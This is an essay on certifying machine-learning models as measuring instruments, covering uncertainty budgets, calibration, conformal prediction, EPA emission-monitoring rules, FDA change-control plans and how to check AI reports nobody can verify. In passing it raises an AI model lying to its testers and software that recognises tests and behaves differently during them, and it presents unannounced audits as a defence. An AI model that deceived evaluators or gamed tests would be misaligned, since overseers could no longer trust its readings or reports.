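A map can also highlight the right place when the model is using the wrong feature. *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning* describes a model that predicts a tumour's mutations from slides of its tissue. The model occasionally attended to faint pen marks on the slides, which was easy to notice. It is harder to tell whether the model detects a particular mutation or the general appearance of tumours with microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair that often accompanies certain mutations. The visible signs of both are in the tumour tissue, so a map could look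 the same either way.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) attached 17 simple classifiers, called probes, at different depths of a chest X-ray model. The probes' confidence on images with and without drains diverged in the later layers, where earlier work had found localised shortcuts. But the team measured confidence as distance from a probability of 0.5, so a higher value could reflect a stronger prediction of either disease or health. The drain labels were also unreliable. Three of the five images the team inspected had drains but were labelled as having none.

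Even a perfect probe shows only that a model contains some information. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a model encodes from what it relies on. A model that screens job applications may encode an applicant's gender without using it in its decision. To test for reliance, researchers have to change the internal feature and see whether the output changes.

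In one experiment, an automated procedure identified misleading cues among a chest X-ray model's internal features. Training the model not to rely on them then raised accuracy in its worst-performing group to its ceiling. Internal analysis can therefore find a shortcut without a person naming it first, at least in an experiment set up to contain one. A negative result is less informative, because the analysis can miss a cue that is still there. Fel and colleagues found that after some methods of removing a cue, a simple probe couldn't detect it but a more complex one could.

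### Does anyone need to understand the mechanism?

Metrologists often do without a full explanation of how a measuring system works. Schiering, Eichstädt and colleagues (2024) write in *Modelling of Measuring Systems* that a "black box" model, fitted only to inputs and outputs, requires in principle no knowledge of the system's internal structure, though users must still evaluate its accuracy. Their example is a fitted curve of how temperature affects the solutions used to calibrate acidity meters. Regnault likewise chose his air thermometers by testing whether they agreed, without explaining why air expands as it does. On this view, a mammogram model that accurately predicts cancer in thousands of new patients can be trusted, and a plausible explanation of how it works would add little.

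Understanding what a model responds to matters because tests prove its performance only under the conditions they cover. The collapsed-lung model had a respectable AUC, but someone who knew that it relied on drains could have predicted where it would fail. Schiering and colleagues note that models based on physics often hold over a wide range of values and are easy to check for plausibility. Without such a model, a tester has little basis for extending a result to a new scanner or an untested group of patients.

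Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different claims. If a good reference exists and the test covers the conditions of use, good performance is enough, and a persuasive explanation is no reason to trust an instrument that performs badly. The case for requiring a mechanism is stronger when the claim goes beyond the tested conditions or when there is no reference at all. But today's explanation methods rarely provide a mechanism in the sense that physics does, and an explanation of one model may not apply to the next version. Žliobaitė therefore treats stability as a precondition for interpreting a model. The explanation also has to hold up when tested. Someone who says that a detector responds to a particular internal feature should be able to predict how altering that feature will change the reading, and then show that the reading changes as predicted.

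## Stating the uncertainty of each reading

An instrument that responds to the right quantity still makes errors, and anyone who acts on its readings needs to know how large those errors might be. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), known as the GUM, describes how metrologists estimate this for conventional instruments. A learned instrument needs more than the GUM's method, which assumes that the formula behind a reading is already known.

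### The uncertainty budget

The GUM starts from a measurement model, an equation that gives the measurand in terms of quantities that people can measure or look up. For example, methane analysts can estimate a leak rate from the mass of gas in the plume, the wind speed and the length of the plume:

leak rate = mass × wind speed / length

The metrologist first corrects every known bias, then assigns each input a standard uncertainty, which is the standard deviation of the values the input could reasonably have. This uncertainty can come from repeated measurements or from other information, such as a calibration certificate. The metrologist then calculates how much each input's uncertainty affects the result and lists these effects in a table called the uncertainty budget.

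| Input | Value | Standard uncertainty | Effect on leak rate (tonnes per hour) | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of methane | 0.50 tonnes | 0.05 | 0.2 | 9% |
| Wind speed | 12 km/h | 3.6 | 0.6 | 82% |
| Length of plume | 3.0 km | 0.3 | 0.2 | 9% |

If the input errors are independent, their effects combine as squares:

√(0.2² + 0.6² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.66 tonnes per hour

Multiplying the total uncertainty of 0.66 by a coverage factor of 2 gives an expanded uncertainty of 1.3, so the analyst reports 2.0 ± 1.3 tonnes per hour. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, about 95% of such intervals will contain the true rate. The uncertainty budget also shows which measurement is most worth spending money to improve. Halving the uncertainty of the wind speed would cut the total from 0.66 to 0.41, but halving that of the mass would cut it only to 0.64.

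This shortcut works when the equation is close to a straight line over the range of likely errors. Otherwise, metrologists use a Monte Carlo method. They draw many sets of inputs at random from their likely values, calculate a reading from each set and see how much the readings vary. The method also works for a neural network, because it only requires running the program.

### What a learned model adds to the budget

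Even a perfect Monte Carlo calculation shows only how errors in the inputs affect the reading. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024) points out that a rule learned from data is itself uncertain, and that many machine-learning methods ignore errors in the inputs.

One way to estimate the uncertainty of the fitted rule is to train several models from different random starting points. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (Harris, Bench and colleagues, 2026) explains how to combine their outputs. Suppose five models estimate a patient's blood pressure as 118, 121, 124, 127 and 130, and each gives its own estimate a standard deviation of 6. The variance between the five estimates is 18 and the average variance within them is 36, so the total uncertainty is √(18 + 36), or about 7.3. Researchers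 call the variance between estimates epistemic uncertainty, which more training data could reduce, and the variance within them aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or missing information in the data.

The reference values used in training are a third source of uncertainty. Many of the annotators' random mistakes average out over a large training set, but all five models will share any bias in the labels, so neither retraining nor a Monte Carlo calculation will reveal it.

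A tester can capture much of this at once by comparing the finished instrument with a separate reference on new cases and subtracting the reference's share of the error, as with soil moisture satellites. Suppose that, after correction for any average difference, the readings and the reference differ with a standard deviation of 2.5, and the reference's own standard uncertainty is 1.5. If the two sets of errors are independent,

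instrument uncertainty = √(2.5² − 1.5²) = √4 = 2.0

and a roughly 95% interval is the reading plus or minus 4.0.

Shared errors would make this interval too narrow. With a correlation of 0.3, it should be ±5.0.

The tester also has to know what kind of error the 1.5 describes. If it is the uncertainty in a single offset shared by every reference value, it adds nothing to the spread of the differences, so the whole 2.5 belongs to the instrument. But the tester has corrected the instrument to match the reference, so the instrument's readings now contain the same unknown offset. The instrument's uncertainty is then √(2.5² + 1.5²), or 2.9, and the interval is ±5.8.

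### Angrisani's power plant

In *Machine Learning-Based Measurement Models* (2025), Angrisani, Arpaia and colleagues give the learned rule its own entry in the uncertainty budget. They estimate that entry with a procedure modelled on instrument calibration. For each reference value, they give the model 30 different sets of inputs, then record how far the average prediction is from the reference and how much the predictions vary. If the result is too uncertain, they collect more or better training data and try again.

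They first tried this on an electrical circuit whose resistance can be calculated with an exact formula. A neural network developed with 5,000 examples gave a resistance that was incompatible with the formula's answer, even allowing for the stated uncertainties, but a network developed with 490,000 examples gave a compatible one.

They then trained a network to estimate a power station's output from the air temperature, air pressure, humidity and condenser vacuum, a task with no practical formula. The inputs contributed an uncertainty of 0.77%. The model contributed 0.14%, which they considered small enough to ignore.

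A follow-up, *Addressing Nonnegligible Model Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Assisted Measurements* (2026), covers cases where the model's share of the uncertainty is too large to ignore. For each random set of inputs, the software calculates a reading and adds many random model errors to it. At the power station, an input uncertainty of 1.5 megawatts and a model uncertainty of 0.6 combined to give 1.7 (the rounded figures give 1.6). The estimated output was 451.0 megawatts, with a 95% interval from 448.0 to 454.1.

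That interval is probably too narrow for someone who takes a single reading. When the researchers tested the same network during development, its typical error was 4.7 megawatts. The 0.6 appears to be the uncertainty of an average of 30 predictions, which is smaller than the spread of single predictions by a factor of √30, or about 5.5. Some of the 4.7 comes from noise that the researchers deliberately added to the inputs, so real readings may be more accurate. But if they were as inaccurate as the test readings, the interval would contain the true output only about half the time. The paper's other example, a network that estimates how much charge is left in a battery, has a similar gap, with a model uncertainty of 0.3 percentage points and a typical error of 2.7.

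### When the output is a class

A land cover model returns a label such as "forest", which has no standard deviation. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, propose that the full statement of uncertainty be a probability for every possible class. The whole team works at the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, one of them in a joint post.

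The probability of the top class is not enough on its own, because it doesn't show how the remaining probability is spread. Suppose two results both give forest a 50% chance. One divides the rest equally among five other classes, while the other gives 46% to grassland and 1% to each of the remaining four. In the second result, forest and grassland together have 96% of the probability. Entropy, a common measure of how widely the probabilities are spread, captures the difference between the two results. On a scale from 0 (certain) to 1 (all classes equally likely), it is 0.84 for the first and 0.50 for the second.

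The full set of probabilities also lets later calculations account for the uncertainty. Suppose a patch of land has a 70% chance of being forest, which stores 100 tonnes of carbon per hectare, and a 30% chance of being grassland, which stores 10 (invented figures). The expected amount is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 10, or 73 tonnes per hectare, with a standard deviation of 41. If the map gave only the label "forest", the next user would calculate 100 tonnes and have no reason to doubt it.

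These calculations depend on the probabilities being right. Bilson and colleagues trained a classifier on 2020 satellite data from part of Scotland. It mislabelled 1.2% of the test pixels from the same year and 5.7% of those from 2021. Its score on a measure that penalises confident mistakes worsened from 0.08 to 0.57, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than knowing only how common each class is. The classifier reported more uncertainty for 2021 but still very little for most pixels, even though its method explicitly allowed for four of the five sources of uncertainty the team had identified.

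The test was also easy. The labels came from earlier maps, and the team kept only pixels whose label had stayed the same for three years and for which the earlier classifier's confidence was above 95%. These pixels made up less than 5% of the area, and error rates on the rest could be much higher.

### Calibrated instruments and calibrated probabilities

An instrument can be calibrated in the machine-learning sense and still need a metrological calibration. Suppose a wrist device reads blood pressure 5 units too high on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and reports every reading as ±11.6 with 95% confidence. The device is calibrated in the machine-learning sense because 95% of its intervals contain the true pressure. But a laboratory that compared it with a reference would find the bias and subtract it, which would narrow the 95% interval to ±7.8.

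An instrument can also be unbiased but understate its uncertainty. If the laboratory removes the bias but the software reports ±4 as a 95% interval, only 68% of the intervals will contain the true pressure.

Testers usually check stated probabilities as Clairity Breast's developers did, by comparing predicted and observed rates within groups of similar predictions. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two rates, weighted by the size of each group. This error can be zero even if the model is badly wrong about the cases that matter most. Suppose a heart monitor gives 1,000 readings, each with a stated probability of 90%. In 900 of them it reports a normal rhythm and is right 94% of the time. In the other 100 it reports atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, and is right 54% of the time. Its expected calibration error is zero because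 it is right 90% of the time overall, even though almost half its atrial fibrillation reports are wrong.

Harris and colleagues report a similar problem in models that detect atrial fibrillation from the light signal used in pulse oximeters and smartwatches. Adjusting the models' probabilities after training made those probabilities reliable overall but not for each class separately. Such adjustments helped some blood pressure models when the test patients had also supplied training data, but generally didn't help with new patients.

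There is no single best method to recommend instead. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) compared eight methods on these tasks and found that the best one depended on how the researchers expressed and scored the uncertainty. Lanza, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning for metrology in manufacturing*, list standardised uncertainty among the main problems to solve before factories can rely on learned instruments.

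### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any model's past errors into an interval with a guaranteed success rate. It doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve or the model to be any good, although a bad model will get wide intervals. For a 95% interval, the steps are:

1. Set aside some cases with reference values, say 199, that played no part in training.
2. Run the model on them and record the size of each error, ignoring its sign.
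3. Sort the errors and find the one at position 0.95 × (199 + 1), which is the 190th smallest. Suppose it is 4.3.
4. Report each new reading as plus or minus 4.3.

The reasoning relies on exchangeability, meaning that the new case could have swapped places with any of the 199 without changing the odds. If so, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 200, and the chance that it is no larger than the 190th smallest of the original errors is 190/200, or 95%. In general, for n calibration cases and a target of 1 − α, the chance that the interval contains the reference value is at least 1 − α and, barring ties, at most

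1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

For a classifier, the same steps produce a set of labels. The error score is one minus the probability the model assigned to the correct class, and the set contains every class whose score is within the limit. A set can contain both "ill" and "healthy", which is valid but unhelpful.

The guarantee is an average over new cases and over possible draws of the calibration cases. With any one set of 199 calibration cases, the true success rate will usually be between 92% and 98%. The rate can also vary greatly between groups. If 90% of patients belong to a group whose intervals succeed 97% of the time, the overall rate can be 95% even if intervals for the other 10% succeed only 77% of the time.

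Testers can calibrate each group separately, but in a group with only 20 calibration cases, the largest error would set the limit. They can also widen the interval when the model's own uncertainty estimate is higher. This often helps with difficult cases, but the guarantee still holds only on average.

The guarantee can fail when conditions change. If errors follow a bell curve and a new scanner makes them typically 1.5 times as large, a 95% interval will contain the true value only about 81% of the time. Repeated readings from the same people cause a less obvious problem. If the 199 cases come from ten patients, they provide little evidence of how errors vary from one patient to another, so the guarantee doesn't extend to an eleventh. Harris and colleagues warn that testing on new patients may violate the assumptions behind some of these methods.

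The guarantee also applies to the reference value rather than the true value, so if the model and the reference share a bias, that bias will shift every interval without widening it.

### Correcting an average with a few checked cases

Sometimes the user needs only an average over many cases, such as the mean soil moisture of a region's fields. Averaging doesn't remove the AI's bias, but in 2023 Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues published a way to correct for it, called prediction-powered inference. The tester obtains reference values for a random sample of cases and adds the average difference to the AI's average:

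corrected mean = mean of AI readings + mean of (reference − AI reading) in the checked cases

Suppose 10,000 AI readings average 30.0 with a standard deviation of 10. In 200 checked cases, the reference is 2.0 lower on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 5. The corrected mean is 28.0, and its standard uncertainty is

√(10²/10,000 + 5²/200) = √(0.01 + 0.125) ≈ 0.37

The 95% interval is therefore 28.0 ± 0.7. Without the checks, the tester would have reported 30.0 ± 0.2, a narrower but wrong interval. If the reference values also had a standard deviation of 10, the 200 checked cases alone would have given an interval of ±1.4, and narrowing it to ±0.7 would have taken about 740 checked cases.

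Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 checks, so another million AI readings would barely reduce it. The AI is useful here because its differences from the reference vary less than the reference values. If they varied more, the tester would do better to ignore the AI and average the 200 reference values. Later versions of the method address this by giving a poor model less weight.

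As with biopsies, checking mainly the cases that look suspicious would distort the result. A bias in the reference also carries over into the corrected mean. If the reference might have a constant offset, with a standard uncertainty of 0.5, the interval widens from ±0.7 to ±1.2. Checking more cases against the same reference won't reduce the uncertainty from the offset.

A precise average also doesn't make the individual readings precise. Subtracting 2.0 from each of the 10,000 readings removes their average bias, but any one of them could still easily be 10 units from its reference value.

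## Granting, limiting and renewing a certificate

Once testers know how large an instrument's errors are, someone has to decide what to certify, under which conditions and for how long. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had detailed rules on this since 2009 for predictive emission monitoring systems. These systems use process data, such as fuel flow and temperature, to estimate how much of a pollutant is leaving a smokestack without analysing the gas. They calculate the estimate with physical equations or, often, with a model fitted to past measurements. Plants choose them partly because they can cost less than gas analysers.

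### Performance Specification 16

Under EPA's *Performance Specification 16* (2023), a plant that wants to use such a system to show continual compliance with an emission limit has to:

1. Declare the operating envelope, which is the minimum and maximum value of each input, and support it with data or engineering calculations.
2. Finish training the system.
3. Compare its predictions with a reference method in at least 27 runs, nine each at low, middle and high load. In a typical run, testers sample the gas for at least 21 minutes, at three or more points across the stack.
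4. Pass tests of relative accuracy, variance and correlation, and correct any bias.
5. Check the sensors daily, audit the system quarterly and repeat a shorter accuracy test every year.

A plant that uses the system only to report excess emissions needs nine runs instead of 27 and can skip the tests of bias, variance and correlation. EPA left systems used in market-based programmes under separate, stricter rules.

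Readings taken outside the envelope don't count as evidence of compliance, even if they are accurate. EPA classes a sensor as defective if its reading falls outside the envelope, even if the sensor is working, because nobody has validated the system's predictions there. If the plant can't support the envelope it declared, it may use the system only within the range of inputs seen during the test. It also can't switch to a fuel that neither the training nor the tests covered. Testers can't control the humidity of the outside air, so the plant has to work out its effect and extrapolate to the conditions it expects.

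An envelope that sets a separate range for each condition can include combinations the system has never encountered. Suppose a plant's operator declares loads from 50% to 100% and air temperatures from −10 to 35 °C, but the plant has run at full load only in winter. Full load on a hot day is inside both ranges, yet the system has no data for that combination. The problem is much greater for a model that reads images, since every pixel can be within its normal range in a picture unlike anything in the training data. Certifiers of such models also need to limit the envelope by scanner, patient group and image quality, and to test the software that rejects images as too unusual to read.

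If the system uses regression, the plant must also make its training data available. An inspector can then see where the data are sparse and ask for test runs there.

### A worked certification test

EPA calculates relative accuracy from the differences between the reference values and the predictions:

confidence term = t × s/√n

relative accuracy = (average difference + confidence term)/average reference value

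Here s is the standard deviation of the differences, n is the number of runs, and t is a statistical multiplier, equal to 2.306 for nine runs. The calculation ignores the sign of the average difference.

Suppose that in nine runs at middle load the reference averages 50 parts per million (ppm), the predictions are 3 ppm too low on average, and s is 4. The confidence term is 2.306 × 4/3, or 3.07, so the relative accuracy is (3 + 3.07)/50, or 12.1%. The limit at this concentration is 20%, so the system passes.

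| Test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Relative accuracy, at each load | At most 10% above 100 ppm and 20% from 10 to 100 ppm; average difference within 2 ppm below that |
| Bias, at middle load | If the average difference exceeds the confidence term, the plant must correct future readings |
| Variance, at each load | Predictions and reference values don't differ in variance by more than chance would explain |
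| Correlation, all loads together | At least 0.8 |

The system also needs no bias correction, because its measured bias of 3 is less than the confidence term of 3.07. If s were 3 instead of 4, the confidence term would be 2.31, and the plant would have to multiply future readings by a correction factor. A noisier system can therefore keep a bias that a more precise one would have to correct. The FDA's draft criteria for pulse oximeters avoid this by requiring confidence that the bias is small, not just a lack of proof that it exists.

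The correlation test is meant to catch a system whose predictions don't follow the emissions, but such a system can easily pass when the three loads produce very different emissions. Suppose the averages are 30, 50 and 70 ppm, and at each load the predictions and the reference values vary independently, both with a standard deviation of 4 ppm. The overall correlation is still about 0.94. The predictions distinguish high load from low load, as the pneumonia model's distinguished one hospital from another, but they don't reflect changes in emissions at a steady load.

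Two other rules make passing easier. The plant may do extra runs and discard up to three at each load. If it does 12 runs and drops the three with the most unusual differences, s typically falls by about 40%. And if emissions average less than half the legal limit, the plant divides by the limit instead of the reference average. With a limit of 150 ppm, the relative accuracy in the example would be 4.0% instead of 12.1%. Dividing by the limit is reasonable for checking whether the plant is under its limit, but not for adding up its total emissions.

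EPA based its accuracy limits largely on what existing systems could achieve. Plant operators objected to the 10% limit for predictive systems because gas analysers used for the same purpose were allowed 20%. EPA replied in *Performance Specification 16 for Predictive Emissions Monitoring Systems* (2009) that the analysers' limit dated from the 1970s and that the great majority of predictive systems it had data on could repeatedly meet 10%. It relaxed the limit at low concentrations, where errors in the reference method make up more of the difference between its readings and the system's. This approach keeps out unusually poor instruments, but it doesn't show that an error of 10% is small enough for the decisions people make with the readings.

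### Drift and re-audit

Some commenters asked EPA to drop the quarterly audits, arguing that predictive systems were "inherently reliable". EPA answered that it knew of no data showing this, and that a system's performance depends on things that change over time. For example, the relationship between fuel flow and emissions that a model learned from a new turbine may no longer hold as the turbine ages.

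The daily check covers only the inputs, for instance by comparing sensors with each other, so it can catch a broken thermometer but not a worn turbine. To detect a worn turbine, the plant has to measure the emissions again. A quarterly audit needs only three half-hour comparisons, and the plant may use a portable analyser. The yearly test needs nine runs at normal load and doesn't repeat the tests of bias, variance and correlation.

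An audit of three runs will reliably detect only large errors. Suppose the system in the example drifts until it reads 8 ppm too low, while the reference still averages 50 ppm and s is still 4 ppm. The audit's limit is 20%, or 10 ppm, and the average of three differences has a standard uncertainty of 4/√3, or 2.3 ppm. Each audit then has about a 19% chance of detecting the drift, and three audits in a row would all miss it about half the time. The yearly test would detect it about four times in five, because it uses more runs and adds the confidence term to the average difference.

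Commenters also doubted that portable analysers could show that a system was accurate to within 10%. One commenter thought the analysers themselves were accurate to within 20%. Under legal metrology's one-third rule, they would have to be accurate to within about 3%. EPA cited a report that found portable analysers comparable to standard methods, but it covered only two gas-fired sources at low concentrations. EPA's stronger answer is that a plant can use the full reference method for its audits.

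A plant that passes every audit in the first year and then the second yearly test, without retraining or tuning the system, may do only one audit the next year, in the middle of the year. EPA refused to waive that audit as well, because a malfunction could otherwise go unnoticed for too long.

A plant must certify its system again if the system fails an audit or a yearly test, or if any change, such as new pollution controls, could significantly alter emissions. It has 60 operating days or 180 calendar days to do so, whichever ends sooner. A plant certified at 80% to 100% of its capacity must also pass new tests over the wider range if it wants to run at 50%.

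### Type approval and laboratory accreditation

EPA certifies each installed system separately. In legal metrology, an authority first approves the design of a mass-produced instrument, such as a shop scale, after testing a sample. Inspectors then check individual instruments before use and at intervals afterwards.

American rules for instruments that measure how much light is blocked by smoke divide the testing in a similar way. According to eCFR's *Appendix B to Part 60*, the manufacturer periodically checks the design on a representative monitor and tests the performance of every monitor. The plant then tests its own monitor after installation, including during a 168-hour trial in normal operation. For hydrogen chloride monitors, one test of whether other gases interfere with the reading can cover every unit of the same make and model, but each installation needs its own accuracy test.

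Type approval seems well suited to software because every copy is identical, though the scanners, patients and staff differ from site to site. The FDA's authorisation of a mammogram model resembles type approval without the local check, since clinics can use the model without repeating the developers' study. A hospital whose scanner or patients differ from those in the study would be wise to run a smaller test of its own.

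Accreditation under the standard ISO/IEC 17025 applies to laboratories, not instruments. An accreditation body assesses whether a laboratory is competent to do particular tests, including whether its methods are valid and its measurements traceable. Accreditation gives some reason to trust the laboratory's results, but an accredited laboratory can still correctly report that an instrument is poor, or test it on cases that don't resemble its intended use.

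Laboratories that use AI have to validate it as part of their methods, and some national institutes sell help with this. According to its brochure *Software validation services*, the Dutch metrology institute VSL offers to test measuring software against its own reference datasets without looking inside the program. For AI, VSL can also review the training data or try to make the software fail. The laboratory gets a declaration that it can use towards its accreditation. The customer's needs determine the procedure, so one declaration may rest on much more evidence than another, and readers have to check which tests VSL carried out.

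### The FDA's change control plans

Developers of AI medical devices often want to improve their models after authorisation, but a significant change normally needs a new submission to the FDA. A law passed in December 2022 gave the agency explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan, which lets a company make the changes described in the plan without another submission.

FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), replaced a version from December 2024. It recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely benefits and risks. The 2024 version covered models that update themselves as well as those that people update by hand. If another company seeks clearance by comparing its device with one that has a plan, it must compare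 it with the version that existed before any changes were made under the plan. This prevents a series of small, unreviewed changes from becoming the standard for the next product.

The main difference from EPA's approach is that regulators review the test in advance but not each result before the new version goes into use. Patients benefit from improvements sooner, but the details of the validation method become very important. If an update that is no better than the old model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a developer who tries 20 such updates has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require new test cases for each.

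Other regulators are moving in the same direction. FDA, Health Canada and MHRA's *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices* sets out five principles that the American, Canadian and British regulators have agreed on. These principles build on an earlier one about monitoring models in use and managing the risks of retraining. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) finalised its *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* describes it as covering both what regulators should consider and what manufacturers' plans should contain. Regulation of generative AI is less settled, and later that month FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to evaluate medical devices that use it before sale and monitor them afterwards.

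### Why retraining makes a new instrument

Retraining replaces the rule that turns data into readings, so evidence about the old rule may not apply to the new one, even if the product keeps its name. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 cases right, and retraining corrects 30 of its mistakes but introduces 30 new ones. Its accuracy hasn't changed, but 30 patients who would have had a correct result now get a wrong one. If most of those patients belong to one group, the new version could be unsafe for that group.

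Retraining can also create false trends. If a new version of a soil moisture product reads 0.02 m³/m³ higher than the old one, a farmer comparing this year with last year will see a change that never happened. Running both versions on the same data for a while would reveal the difference.

Some software updates don't need a full certification test. A tester can keep a large set of inputs and run the old and new versions on it. If a developer has changed only the screen layout, the readings should be identical and the certificate can remain valid. If the readings differ, the tester can get reference values mainly for the cases where the versions disagree, since only those cases can make one version more accurate than the other. If the versions disagree on 300 of 10,000 new cases, the tester needs 300 reference values to compare them, instead of 10,000. To catch mistakes that both versions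 make, the tester also needs reference values for a random sample of the cases where they agree.

EPA is not entirely strict about this. It requires a new nine-run test when a plant replaces an important sensor in a way that changes the system's training data. But its list of continuing checks allows optional training after a certification or yearly test, as long as the variance and correlation results are within limits. If the plant trains the system on the readings from that test, those readings can't also show that the retrained system is accurate.

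### Who holds the test data and who pays

Under Performance Specification 16, the plant is responsible for testing its own system. EPA relies on prescribed methods and requires the plant to hand over all data sheets and calculations. This works fairly well for smokestacks because another team can repeat the measurements with a gas analyser. It would work less well for an instrument that predicts five-year cancer risk, because repeating the test takes years and the developer might hold all the data.

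Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) argues in *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* that institutes like itself should test AI because they are independent of the competing companies. It acknowledges that such institutes have far less money and fewer staff than large technology companies, and that regulators or specialist organisations should probably do the continuing assessment of AI systems. NPL has an interest in institutes doing this work because it plans to offer such testing as a service, but its argument about independence is sound.

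A laboratory's independence depends on how it is paid as well as who owns it. A developer who can choose among several laboratories, and publish only the best result, will tend to favour lenient ones. Making the developer pay is reasonable, since taxpayers would otherwise pay to test a private product. But the regulator should choose the laboratory, the fee should be the same whether the instrument passes or fails, and the laboratory should send every result to the regulator. These rules would cause some delay, and in a specialised field the regulator may struggle to find a laboratory that has the expertise and has never worked for the developer.

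The tester, not the developer, should hold the test data. A public dataset is a poor final test for a learned instrument because developers can train on it, deliberately or by accident. Even a secret dataset becomes less useful if the tester reports which cases the instrument got wrong, because the developer can then fix those cases without improving the instrument elsewhere. To limit this, the tester can report only overall and subgroup results and add new cases regularly. The tester can eventually publish the old cases so that outsiders can look for mistakes in the reference values. Unannounced audits on ordinary working data also help, because some car makers' software recognised emissions tests and behaved differently during them.

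### What to put in the certificate

A certificate that says only "validated" does little to help someone decide whether to rely on a reading. The example below is for the invented mammogram model whose claim includes offering an MRI scan to women who score 3% or more.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model, version 3.1, estimates the probability that a pathologist will confirm invasive breast cancer within five years of the scan |
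| Envelope | Women aged 50 to 69 with no history of breast cancer; listed machines; mammograms that a radiologist read as normal |
| Evidence | Five-year follow-up of 9,000 women with scores near 3%, from clinics that supplied no training data; the tester's name, the exclusions and all subgroup results, including failures |
| Uncertainty | 2.9% of these women developed cancer, with a 95% interval from 2.6% to 3.2%; this describes the group, not any one woman |
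| Expiry | Three years after issue, or when the developer changes the model, if that is sooner |
| Withdrawal | A failed yearly audit, an unreported change to the software, or proof that the developer trained on the test data |

The envelope needs to be built into the software as well as written in the document. If a clinic uploads a scan from an unlisted machine, the model should withhold the score or mark it as uncertified. EPA similarly requires a plant to be able to detect inputs outside the envelope and alert the operator.

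A five-year prediction is hard to audit every year, but clinics can count early diagnoses. Suppose earlier follow-up suggests that 60 of 20,000 women with a certain mix of scores should be diagnosed in the first year. Even if that rate still holds, the count will usually vary by chance between about 45 and 75, so an audit can detect only errors of more than about a quarter. It can't show whether the model is still accurate about the fifth year. The auditor can also check whether the scores have shifted, which takes days instead of years. A shift could come from a new scanner or from a real change in the women attending, so it should prompt an investigation rather than automatic withdrawal of the certificate.

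The certificate should also state what happens to earlier readings after a failed audit. The fault could have begun at any time since the last audit the instrument passed, so every reading since then is in doubt. A plant may have to re-estimate months of smokestack emissions. A clinic using the mammogram model would have to find and reassess the women it had told were at low risk. It can do this only if it kept their images and recorded which version of the model produced each score.

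## Checking AI reports that people cannot verify

The certificate for the mammogram model depends on knowing which women later developed cancer. A general AI system, such as a language model, may make reports for which nobody has a comparable record of the truth. Someone might ask it whether a 300-page proof is sound, whether a reactor design has a hidden flaw, or whether another AI model is lying. If no available person can confirm or refute the answer by inspecting it, the tester needs another way to check it.

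The tester can check some reports by waiting for the answer or getting it from a machine. For others, the tester can ask a weaker judge, compare several models or look for contradictions. For the rest, the tester has to argue from reports that people could check.

### Waiting for the outcome

People can check a forecast only once the outcome is known. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests in which AI programs and professional forecasters answer the same questions. It scores them on the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point lead is roughly the difference between giving the actual outcome 61% and giving it 50%.

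*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the top ten bots by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer 2026 gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the contest shows that neither team is far ahead, but not that they are equally good.

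A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. The good result therefore applies to a selected team, and anyone certifying such a team has to select it before seeing its answers to the test questions.

The comparison with people can also go out of date. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares new AI forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. But the organisers last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and have extrapolated since, which they say gets less reliable over time. The AI systems' accuracy doesn't have this problem, because it is measured against new outcomes.

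A good record in forecasting contests is evidence that a system's probabilities are reliable for similar questions over similar periods. Contest questions need clear answers within months, so the record is weak evidence about a forecast for 2060. It's also no evidence that the reasons the system gives for its forecasts are correct.

### Formal proofs

A formal proof can be checked as soon as it is written. In a language such as Lean, every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called a kernel checks the steps mechanically, so the reader doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which the AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Six checkers accept the proof,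 although nobody can explain why it works.

A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI, or 13%, did not state the theorem the accompanying paper claimed. A kernel can't detect this error, because it checks whether the proof establishes the statement, not whether the statement is the one people care about.

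The invariant subspace problem shows how much can depend on one word. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator (a rule for transforming vectors) on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has a closed subspace, other than the zero vector alone and the whole space, that the operator maps into itself. In December 2026, Anthropic released a proof by its AI model that the answer is no. The proof gives an operator that has no such subspace.

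If the Lean file had used "Banach space" instead of "Hilbert space", it would have proved something mathematicians had known for decades. If it had left out "closed", the claim would have been false. This is because, for any operator T and nonzero vector x, the finite linear combinations of x, Tx, T²x, ... form a subspace that T maps into itself and that never fills an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space.

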